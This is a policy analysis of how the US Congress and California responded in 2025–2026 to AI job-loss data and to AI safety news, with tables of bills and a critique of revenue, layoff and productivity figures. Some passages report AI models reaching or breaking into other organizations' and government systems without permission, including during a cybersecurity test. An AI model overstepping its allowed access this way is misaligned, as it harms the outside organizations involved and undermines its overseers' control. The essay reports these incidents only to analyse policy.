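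Representative Greg Casar of Texas followed on August 7 with the AI Tax and Work Protection Act. It would tax a company's revenue from AI products or the value of the tokens it sells (the units in which developers charge for a model's output), whichever is higher. A new Work Protection Administration would spend the money on jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. The press release *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) cites Amodei's prediction of very high unemployment before it mentions any layoffs.

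Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill on September 24 to create the AI Horizon Fund. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), the fund would start with $30 billion and then be funded by taxes on digital advertising, AI usage and AI companies' excess profits. It would pay for programs that lead into new careers, and the bill would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of wages for 26 weeks. A broader plan that Kelly published a year earlier also raised questions about the safety of commercial and military AI. The bill leaves those questions out, even though Kelly introduced it in the month when AI safety was most prominent in Congress.

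The last of these bills came from Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon on October 23. Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that the bill would widen eligibility for unemployment insurance, lengthen benefits when unemployment is high and create an allowance for gig workers and others outside the system. Workers displaced by technology could receive up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrained. The five titles of the US Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) cover regular benefits, extended benefits, retraining, jobseekers and taxes. None concerns the safety of AI models.

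| Bill | Introduced | What it would do | Support and stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | November 2025 | Require reports on AI's effects on jobs | Bipartisan, introduced |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | December 2025 | Improve federal data, disclose AI's part in mass layoffs | Bipartisan, discussed at a subcommittee hearing |
| Workforce of the Future Act | December 2025 | Fund training | Three Democrats, introduced |
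| AI Workforce Training Act | By March 2026 | Support training | Introduced |
| Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act | Early 2026 | Support training | Introduced |
| Economy of the Future Commission Act | Early 2026 | Set up an advisory commission | Bipartisan, introduced |
| Sanders's stock tax | June 2026 | Give the government half of large AI companies | No co-sponsors |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (Casar) | August 2026 | Tax AI companies to create public jobs | Two Democratic co-sponsors |
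| AI Horizon Fund bill (Kelly) | September 2026 | Tax technology companies to fund careers and benefits | No co-sponsors |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act (Wyden) | October 2026 | Expand unemployment insurance, pay workers to retrain | Three Democratic co-sponsors |

No bill in the table contains a frontier safety duty. The later bills would transfer far more money than the earlier ones, and Republican support fell as the amounts grew. Wyden's bill has the best-placed backers, because one of its co-sponsors is Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats reelected as their leader on December 1 after winning a majority. But most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and the Democrats will have 56.

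Wyden described the bill as preparation for job losses that people feared. As Blake notes, AI had not yet caused widespread unemployment. Congress may respond differently to a sharp rise in actual unemployment, but nobody could have observed that response by the end of 2026.

### September 2026

Pressure for a safety law began to build in August. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia proposed adding language on containing AI systems to the Frontier Act, a broad bill on advanced AI from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte. He also called for a committee to amend the bill and vote on it in September, as Kelley reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

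In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives." *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) recounts that the next day Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which one of its models had reached other organizations' systems during a cybersecurity test. Over the rest of the month Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reported further cases of models breaking into or probing outside systems without permission. Some of OpenAI's cases involved US and Australian government websites.

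On September 9, OpenAI published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), which called for mandatory national safety rules and urged Congress to pass them before it adjourned. Chris Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs, gave three reasons, none of which was an economic signal. The first was the capabilities of OpenAI's new model, Astra. The second was early evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, since agents could now do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. The third was an essay in which the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution."

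A company's account of why it changed its lobbying deserves some skepticism, particularly when a former employee has just accused it of recklessness. But OpenAI also endorsed four California bills that day, including some it had previously declined to support, and attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities.

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that Coxon's warning had jolted some legislators into paying attention while Congress was still out of Washington. Democrat Amy Klobuchar, Republican Ted Cruz and the Republican majority leader, John Thune, were already drafting a safety bill, which Gold's sources thought was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it would address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026)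 reported that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and on September 12 OpenAI CEO Sam Altman agreed to match Anthropic's commitment. Opposition also hardened. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN on September 13 that Congress should "not smother American innovation," and the next day President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

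On September 15 Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on a bill they had introduced a year earlier, which would create a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their letter, in which they argued that recent break-ins by groups of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger to the country's computer systems. Other sponsors also revived older proposals. Trahan and Obernolte promoted the Frontier Act, and Democrat Ted Lieu promoted a bill with Republican Nathaniel Moran to require a "kill switch" that a person could activate.

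Johnson had signaled that the House would do nothing about AI before it left for a six-week recess. Some House Democrats asked him to postpone the recess until Congress passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). On September 16, one week after Lehane declared the window open, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described it as "essentially shut" until after the midterms.

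By September 29 the bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a bill before the election. Republican senators then blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills, one of them Warner's. The Senate did pass two other Warner bills, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax agency, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). Fast-tracking needs the consent of every senator, so a single objection can stop a bill that most senators might support.

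In a month of warnings about human extinction, the one AI measure that Congress might plausibly have passed before the election was about electricity bills. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) describes it as a "relatively toothless" attempt to control what AI adds to consumers' costs. This is weak evidence that economic grievances move legislators more than extinction warnings do.

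### Promises from companies, and three stronger bills

The companies and the White House moved faster than Congress. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 25 and announced on September 28 that safety concerns had led it to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, its latest model. On September 29 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed an accord with Trump. They agreed to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings.

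The accord is voluntary, and Trump had dismissed the danger two weeks before signing it. But the administration followed up in October, when Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, who promised to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The task force later gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire their external auditors.

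Other responses in October also relied mostly on cooperation. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The Federal Trade Commission went further and subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on their security incidents. It did so within an existing consumer protection investigation, so it needed no new law.

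Anthropic circulated its own draft bill among a few congressional offices in October. Under the draft, registered outside evaluators would assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The government could ask a court to block a model only if it created an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Safety advocates criticized the draft as weaker than the Frontier Act. Anthropic said it would reconsider the thresholds and revise the part that overrode state laws.

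Stronger bills appeared after the election. In early December, Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate, three House members released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Trahan put forward a revised Frontier Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would require a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. Unlike the Senate negotiators' September draft, none would override stronger state laws.

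The MONITOR Act would require a license before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator limit how fast they increase their models' capabilities. It is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

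| | Response to news and forecasts of job losses | Response to incidents and warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Period | March 2025 to October 2026 | August to December 2026 |
| Duties on frontier developers | None | Evaluations and government power to block models |
| Furthest point in Congress | A subcommittee hearing | Attempts to fast-track two bills in the Senate, which Republicans blocked |
| Commitments from companies | None | The accord, plus pledges to slow development |
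| Federal laws | None | None |

Congress can pass laws about AI when it wants to. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, bans publishing intimate images without the subject's consent, including images made with AI. Legisletter's *AI Regulation* adds that in January 2026 the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of deepfakes sue. Neither bill depended on a jobs report or a capability evaluation. Both address a harm that is easy to picture and that victims can describe to a committee, and neither requires much of the developers of the most capable models.

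A scandal can also produce binding rules quickly. On October 29, *The New York Times* reported that US officials suspected a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of being a Chinese intelligence asset. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on advanced AI chips on November 16. Members of both parties also pushed for tighter export controls in the annual defense bill. The department could act without a vote in Congress, and the parties agree more easily on China than on regulating American companies.

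### Did legislators react to evaluations?

Much of what moved legislators in September falls outside the plan's first premise, which compares economic signals with capability evaluations. The news that month included incidents in which models did something to outsiders, warnings from people who had worked on the models, and claims about what the newest models could achieve. Published test results played a smaller part.

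The incidents are most clearly linked to legislators' actions. Subramanyam called for new language after the August incident, and Hawley and Blumenthal cited the break-ins as the reason for a vote. Warnings from staff were also important. Gold credits Coxon's resignation with waking up legislators, and Solender describes several bipartisan efforts that began in the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke out. Even a legislator who cannot interpret a benchmark can understand a resignation in which someone gives up a well-paid job and accuses a former employer of endangering everyone.

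Lehane's statement is the best evidence that capability results mattered. The finding that agents could do several days of a researcher's work on some tasks is close to a capability evaluation, although the developer had tested its own models. It may have influenced OpenAI's position more than it influenced Congress. The legislators whom Gold and Solender quote spoke of risks, incidents and the need to act, but none cited a test score.

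Evaluations did contribute indirectly. At least one of the break-ins happened during a cybersecurity evaluation, and might not have occurred without it. Cruz's concern about biological and nuclear threats also matches dangers that developers routinely test for. Most importantly, legislators wanted evaluation as a remedy. Hawley and Blumenthal complained that "industry-led evaluations are not enough," and each of the three December bills would create a system of testing. A law may therefore depend on test results even if they did little to persuade legislators to pass it.

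All these kinds of news arrived within days of one another, so nobody can say how much each contributed. If the August break-in hadn't happened, Coxon's warning might have gone unnoticed, and without that warning the break-ins might have looked like ordinary security failures. The episode is evidence against the broad claim that economic news moves legislators more than news of dangerous AI does. It is much weaker evidence on the narrower claim about test results alone. Advocates could accept that evaluations rarely persuade Congress and still conclude that they should prepare for an incident instead of a jobs report.

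### Why the comparison is uneven

The September news had a big advantage over the jobs news because something had actually gone wrong. In Kingdon's terms, the break-ins were much closer to a focusing event, while jobs news in this period reported an indicator that had barely moved. A sudden wave of layoffs that employers openly blamed on AI might have produced the same urgency. A fairer test would compare the break-ins with an economic shock of similar size, but the American economy had not had one.

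The timing also made it harder to pass a law in September. The House was about to leave for six weeks, and both parties were preparing for an election. Solender observes that the parties now tend to resume cooperating in crises, and cites the laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns that Congress passed after the January 6 attack and the COVID-19 pandemic. The infrastructure and semiconductor laws took many months. Congress passed the gun law about a month after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, so the September negotiators' three weeks or so was very little time, but not necessarily too little.

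Trump opposed binding rules throughout, and his opposition would also be an obstacle to a law prompted by layoffs. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cites his opposition as background to the lack of agreement. The failure in September therefore doesn't show that safety news has little influence on legislators, since economic news didn't overcome the resistance of Trump and the same Republican leaders either.

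The election changed some of those conditions. Democrats won both chambers on November 3, and an NBC exit poll found that 56 percent of voters considered AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress, as Hendrix reported in *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* (2026). Because the question combined AI and data centers, a voter angry about a data center's effect on electricity bills would have given the same answer as one afraid of losing control of AI. The result gives legislators a reason to act on AI but doesn't show which of these concerns they should address.

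The election could therefore have done as much as the incidents to produce the stronger bills of December. Their sponsors were writing for a Congress that Democrats would control, after a campaign in which economic complaints about AI had been prominent. The new leadership had not decided how to handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, due to become speaker in January, had declined to rule out a special House panel on it, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. On December 2, *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026) was still urging Congress to act.

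Several legislators have worked on both AI's economic effects and its safety. Hawley and Warner worked together on the bill to report job losses, and each also pressed for a vote on a safety bill. In June, Sanders wanted to take half of the AI companies for the public, and in September he wanted to ban superintelligence. Sara Jacobs co-sponsored Casar's tax and then helped to release the SAFE AI Act. They evidently cared about both subjects, but they put them in separate bills. If economic news led legislators toward rules for dangerous models, these four would have been the most likely to combine the two.

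### How individual legislators respond

The record in Congress shows what legislators did, but their motives are harder to establish. A field experiment offers some help. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 US state legislators about AI policy. Some emails told a story and others offered expert information. The researchers recorded whether legislators followed the links and whether they signed up for a webinar.

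Stories engaged legislators at least as well as expert information did, which supports the suspicion that a technical report is not the best way to reach a politician, even on a technical subject. This doesn't favor layoffs over dangerous models as a topic, because both can make a good story, such as a clerk who lost a job to software or an AI agent that got into a government website. Because following a link doesn't commit a legislator to anything, the experiment measured attention and not support for a law.

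Between late 2024 and May 2025, staff of the campaign group ControlAI met more than 70 members of the British and devolved parliaments to argue that advanced AI could cause human extinction, a message that polls badly among the public. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) reports that very few of them were up to date on the subject. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had supported the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

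Warnings of extinction evidently don't put off every politician, although they scored lowest in the American and British message tests. A private meeting allows questions and follow-up, which a survey message does not. But ControlAI was reporting on its own campaign, and legislators who accept a meeting are probably more open to the argument than those who ignore the invitation. Also, nobody briefed a similar group about jobs for comparison.

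### Laws in California and a delay in Britain

State legislatures have passed laws on frontier AI, but Congress has not. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI developers, in September 2025, almost a year before the break-ins. AI had not caused a sharp rise in unemployment by then either, so the law's passage did not require a large economic shock or a dramatic incident.

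California also passed laws on both subjects in September 2026. On September 9 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. OpenAI endorsed the bills that day, after the legislature had passed them, so Lehane's statement can't explain their passage. On September 30 Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which bars employers from relying on AI alone to discipline or fire workers. But he vetoed other bills that labor groups supported, including one that would have restricted the replacement of mental health workers with AI. As in Congress, the bills protecting workers were separate from those on AI safety.

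California enacted more laws on other harms from AI and technology. In the same month, Newsom signed 13 bills on children's safety online, several of which dealt with matters other than AI, and seven on data centers' use of energy and water. The number of bills doesn't measure their importance, since one strict law on frontier models could matter more than a dozen narrow ones. Still, it is some evidence that news about harm to children or the local effects of data centers is at least as promising for an advocate in a state capital as news about layoffs.

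Britain shows that early government interest and support among legislators may not be enough to produce legislation. In July 2024, the Labour government said in the speech that sets out its legislative program that it would seek to put requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. Ministers had still not introduced a bill when ControlAI passed 100 parliamentary supporters almost a year and a half later.

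## How reliable are revenue, layoff and productivity figures as signals?

An organization campaigning on economic news needs a figure that legislators will repeat and that will withstand opponents' scrutiny. None of the three signals meets both requirements. AI developers' revenue plainly comes from AI, but it doesn't measure harm. Counts of AI layoffs are easy to cite in a speech, but they depend on the reasons employers choose to give. Productivity statistics come from a careful official agency, but economists can only estimate how much AI contributes to them.

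### Revenue

On September 29, 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, attributed the figure to unnamed people familiar with the company's finances. Nine days later, the reported figure was $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explained that the difference was due to accounting.

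Many customers buy AI services through a cloud provider, which keeps part of the price. Suppose a customer pays $100 and the provider keeps $20. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the provider's $20 as an expense. On certain partner sales, OpenAI records only its own share, here $80. Either way, the company keeps $80, and both methods comply with US accounting rules. Which one applies depends on who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the service. Investors wanted to compare the two companies directly, so someone recalculated OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, and that larger figure reached the press.

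The mix-up may have distorted OpenAI's reported growth as well as its reported revenue. According to the September report, revenue had grown by more than 70 percent since the start of July, which implies that it started at about $41 billion. If that earlier figure included only OpenAI's share of partner sales, revenue measured the same way rose from $41 billion to $50 billion, or about 22 percent. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

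These figures are also annualized, meaning that a company projects its sales from a short period over a full year. The method suits a fast-growing business, but the results are easy to misquote. Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, while its annualized revenue in July 2026 was about $65 billion. An advocate who told a committee that Anthropic "made $65 billion" would be presenting a projection as actual revenue.

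Private companies have no regular process for correcting such figures, and they have a strong interest in what the figures show. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when the $70 billion figure came out. Their sales figures should become more reliable if they go public, because listed companies have to report actual sales in regular accounts.

AI's contribution is easier to isolate in revenue figures than in layoff or productivity figures, at least for companies that sell little besides AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a working paper by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI developers already account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output, but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. A minority of heavy users could therefore produce record revenue while most workplaces change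 little.

There is little evidence that revenue news influences anyone except investors, and even they look at more than sales. On July 23, 2026, Alphabet and Tesla reported large increases in revenue, but both had spent more cash than they brought in. The seven biggest US technology companies lost about $800 billion in market value that day. Some legislators, including Sanders, Casar and Kelly, treat revenue as something to tax in their bills.

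A safety advocate could still quote from the share offering documents. In its prospectus, which describes the company to potential investors, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose an "existential risk" to humanity. A legislator may find that harder to dismiss than a campaigner's warning, because Anthropic was addressing people it wanted to invest.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

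The usual source for the number of AI layoffs is Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago company that employers hire to help dismissed workers find new jobs. Every month it adds up the job cuts US employers have announced and sorts them by industry, state and the employer's reason. It has recorded AI as a reason since 2023. The company gains publicity from the report, but it has no obvious interest in whether employers blame AI or the economy.

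The latest *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), published on December 3, counted 75,321 announced job cuts in November, up from 43,994 in October. Employers named AI as a reason for 20,992 of the November cuts, compared with 1,265 in October (Human Resources Director, *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May*, 2026).

AI's effect on work is unlikely to have grown almost seventeenfold in a month. The count of job cuts attributed to AI has swung before. *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* (Revell, 2026) reported that AI was the most common stated reason for three months in a row in spring. The company called the next three months quiet.

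A few large employers can cause such swings. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, the sector's highest monthly total since at least 2012. Ohio employers announced 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Procter & Gamble, an Ohio-based consumer products company, said that month that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, citing AI among its reasons. This multi-year plan probably explains much of what looks like a sudden wave of dismissals.

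The same report also supports two opposite headlines:

| | January–November 2025 | January–November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts attributed to AI | 54,694 | 142,393 | +160% |
| Cuts for all other reasons | 1,116,127 | 550,117 | −51% |
| All announced cuts | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | −41% |

AI layoffs have more than doubled while layoffs overall have fallen by two-fifths, so advocates and their opponents can both cite accurate figures, though neither proves much. A good part of the overall decline came from government employers, whose cuts fell 92 percent from their very high level in 2025 for reasons that have little to do with AI.

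Announced cuts are also plans. Some never happen, and others take years. Journalists often leave this out. On the day the report came out, for example, Giella wrote in Newsweek that more than 75,000 jobs "were shed" in November (*These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, 2026).

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' job-cut figures seem to stay fixed once published. Its *Challenger Report* (2025) put AI-attributed cuts in the first eleven months of 2025 at 54,694, and the company used the same number a year later. That makes the series convenient to quote, but it is stable because it records employers' statements, which still count if the employer cancels the cuts or turns out to have had another motive.

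Politicians do use this source. A report on AI and jobs from Rep. Foushee's office (2025) cites Challenger's count for October 2025 alongside the official employment figures. Its speed may be part of the reason. Challenger published its October count on November 6, while a lapse in government funding delayed the official employment report for September until November 20.

### Official layoff notices

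The federal WARN Act and similar state laws require larger employers to give notice before a mass layoff. In March 2025 New York added a question to its notice form, asking whether "technological innovation or automation" had contributed to the layoff. An employer that answers yes must name the technology. The National Law Review reported that a little over a year later, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had answered yes. Either AI was not contributing to mass layoffs there, or employers were not reporting it.

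New York employers announced 19,756 job cuts in November 2025 alone. The form may be part of the problem. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until the state gives clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

Employers also write announcements and notices for different readers. A public announcement reaches investors, who may like to hear that a company is automating. A notice goes to a state labor department, and an employer gains nothing from admitting there that software replaced its staff. The contrast between zero and 142,393 therefore shows how much employers' stated reasons depend on their audience, but one count covers a single state and the other the whole country, so the two can't be compared to measure how much employers exaggerate.

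Better official counts may be coming. In October 2026, Connecticut began requiring employers to disclose AI's part in layoffs. California will do so from July 2027 under a law that Governor Newsom signed on September 30, and the state must then publish a summary every quarter. But the law doesn't change the penalties or the size of layoff that requires a notice, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. In Congress, the bills to improve labor data would extend similar disclosure nationwide. Until these rules produce results, advocates have to work with a count that depends on press statements and an official one that is still empty.

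### Why a company might credit AI for other cuts

Companies can make layoffs sound like progress by saying that AI lets them do the same work with fewer people, whereas blaming overhiring admits a mistake and blaming weak sales worries shareholders. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, thinks some large technology companies have been doing this. In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (冯, 2026), a Chinese article on whether AI has really raised productivity, Mihov calls AI an excuse for correcting excessive hiring during and after the pandemic. An executive whose company had publicly blamed AI told him that the cuts were really "right-sizing."

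That is one economist's account of one private conversation, so it can't be used to judge how common the practice is. Some employers surely have replaced workers with AI. Others may cut staff to pay for AI equipment, in which case AI is a cause of the job losses without having taken over anyone's work. Employers who fear a public backlash have the opposite incentive and may describe automation as restructuring.

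AI can also increase employment, which layoff counts don't measure. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026), a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how the boom in data centers and AI stocks had affected the US economy. He found that it had lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points. The estimate comes from a single model and covers only the effects of extra spending. By this estimate, AI reduced unemployment in the same period in which employers blamed it for more than 140,000 planned job cuts.

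### What labor market research found in 2026

Researchers can compare occupations that AI could affect heavily with those it could not, rather than rely on employers' explanations. Four results from the second half of 2026 are somewhat mixed.

*No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations than in other occupations, but it found no discernible fall in total employment.

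Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. This is a reason for caution about the other studies, because a weak economy usually hurts young applicants first, with or without AI. But it doesn't contradict the French result, because hiring can fall everywhere and still fall further in exposed occupations.

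The largest number came from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. They calculated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment had dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers offered AI only as a possible cause.

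This estimate depends heavily on its starting points. If companies hired too many office workers during the pandemic, as Mihov believes, some decline from 2023 levels was likely even without AI. April 2023 was also only five months after the release of ChatGPT, when few employers could have reorganized around it. The Stanford and French analyses are better evidence of AI's role because they compare more and less exposed workers in the same economy. But exposed occupations, such as programming, may have been declining for other reasons.

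Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, describe the effects on the labor market as small and somewhat mixed, with some sign of harm to early-career workers and workers in a few narrow occupations. In October, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (*Human Resources Director*, 2026) similarly contrasted employers' claims with weaker evidence in the labor data.

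AI could close off a large number of entry-level jobs while the layoff count stayed low, so anyone waiting for layoffs may miss the change. A graduate who doesn't get a first job appears in no layoff notice or Challenger report. The Stanford result concerns how many young people have jobs, the French one concerns hiring, and the Burning Glass researchers say that their gap consists of people whom employers never hired. Jobs that are never advertised are also less visible politically than layoffs, because there is no specific date for people to react to and no event that leads workers to picket or a mayor to demand an explanation.

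### Productivity

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates output per hour every quarter and routinely revises its estimates, as it did in *Second Quarter 2026, Revised*. In November 2026, its *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* compared the third quarter with the same quarter of 2025. Between the second and third quarters, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, according to the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

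The bureau then raised the quarterly productivity growth rate to 4.9 percent on December 8 (Reuters, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, 2026). Economists had expected 4.5 percent, because the government had already raised its estimate of economic growth in the quarter from 3.4 to 4.3 percent. If the earlier quarters aren't revised, productivity growth over the whole year would rise from 2.1 to about 2.4 percent. Within five weeks, an advocate could have quoted an official figure of 2.1, 3.6 or 4.9 percent.

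A growth rate of 2.1 percent also does not look unusual. In July, 冯 reported Furman's calculation that productivity had grown by an average of 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019, nearly three years before ChatGPT was released. Furman thought AI might have added about 0.5 percentage points in total over that time. At 2.1 percent a year, productivity would have grown by more than 14 percent by mid-2026, so AI would account for roughly one-thirtieth of the growth.

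By November, Furman believed AI was beginning to raise productivity, but he called the signs "debatable and not large." Carollo and colleagues conclude that the recent improvement in productivity probably reflects developments from before generative AI spread.

Mihov was more skeptical. He studied total factor productivity, the part of growth that added equipment and labor can't explain. It should rise if AI lets the same workers and machines produce more. He found no such rise behind the growth of 2024 and 2025, and said in July that the measure had turned negative in 2026. The strong third quarter came afterward. Quarterly productivity is volatile, so one good quarter doesn't refute him, but it shows how quickly a confident reading of the series can look out of date.

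AI's contribution to productivity growth is hard to isolate because output per hour rises for many reasons. Employers may buy better machines, close their least efficient sites or meet higher demand without hiring. The American economy grew quickly in the third quarter of 2026 while employers added only 63,000 jobs a month on average. AI may have contributed to that growth regardless of its usefulness at work, because spending on data centers and rising share prices had increased demand.

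AI could also be producing large gains at the best firms that barely show in the national productivity figure. Furman estimates that perhaps 10 percent of firms have learned to use AI well and gained substantially from it. Most have not really adopted it, and some are less productive for now because they pay people to experiment with it.

Many people who quote the bureau's figures have an interest in what they show, though nobody has accused the bureau itself of having one. Compton (2026), in *AI could unleash ‘single greatest productivity revolution’ if Washington avoids overreach*, describes a report by the advocacy group Unleash Prosperity, whose cofounder Stephen Moore uses promised productivity gains to argue against fears of disaster. Mihov mentions that these gains are also used to argue that the Federal Reserve should cut interest rates, and considers that argument far too optimistic.

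Politicians and officials tend to treat productivity growth as good news. A safety organization could cite strong growth as proof that AI is powerful enough to need rules, but its opponents would use the same figure to argue that rules would be expensive.

### Easy to repeat, hard to attribute

The statement "Employers blamed AI for 20,992 job cuts last month" needs no explanation. To present the Stanford finding accurately, an advocate has to explain what makes a job "exposed" to AI, which workers the young people were compared with, and why their employment might have differed even without AI. The more carefully researchers separate the effects of AI from other causes, the more explanation their result needs.

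Showing that AI eliminated 500 jobs in a town requires knowing how many jobs the town would have had without AI, which nobody can observe. Researchers estimate that number from comparison groups, past trends or economic models, all of which an opponent can dispute. A company can avoid the problem in a press release by asserting a cause. Revenue is an exception because it is both easy to repeat and clearly due to AI, but an advocate would still have to connect it to a harm.

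Careful wording reduces the risk. The statement "Employers have attributed 142,393 planned job cuts to AI this year" will remain true whatever economists later conclude. But it relies on listeners trusting the employers, and a legislator or journalist who repeats it may shorten it to "AI has destroyed 142,393 jobs."

### What a false alarm costs

A simple calculation shows how often an advocate might misread layoffs. Suppose that over the next few years there is a 20 percent chance of a large wave of layoffs caused by AI and a 30 percent chance of a similar wave caused by an ordinary downturn. Suppose employers would publicly blame AI in 90 percent of the waves it caused, and in 60 percent of ordinary downturns because it makes a better story. The chance of a wave that AI caused and was blamed for is then 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 percent, and the chance of an ordinary downturn blamed on AI is 0.3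 × 0.6, also 18 percent. An organization that acted whenever employers blamed AI would be wrong about the cause half the time.

If employers blamed AI in only 20 percent of ordinary downturns, the organization would be right three times out of four. These probabilities are invented, but they show that the signal's value depends on how honest employers are in downturns as well as on how often AI actually destroys jobs.

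The evidence from November 2026 doesn't rule out an ordinary economic explanation. Employers attributed 25,107 cuts to market and economic conditions, more than to AI, making those conditions the most common reason for the third month in a row. Insurers announced a record 5,711 cuts, and Allstate named AI as a factor in its own. The industry's previous record was 5,459, in November 2008, during the financial crisis.

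A downturn could even begin with AI's commercial failure. If investors lost faith in AI companies, falling share prices and canceled data centers would lead to job losses. In Furman's simulation, an end to the boom would reduce economic growth by about half a percentage point in the following year, well short of a recession. Technology companies might still lay off many people, and some would presumably mention AI. An advocate who cited those layoffs as proof that AI was becoming too powerful would be wrong, because AI's commercial failure would have caused them.

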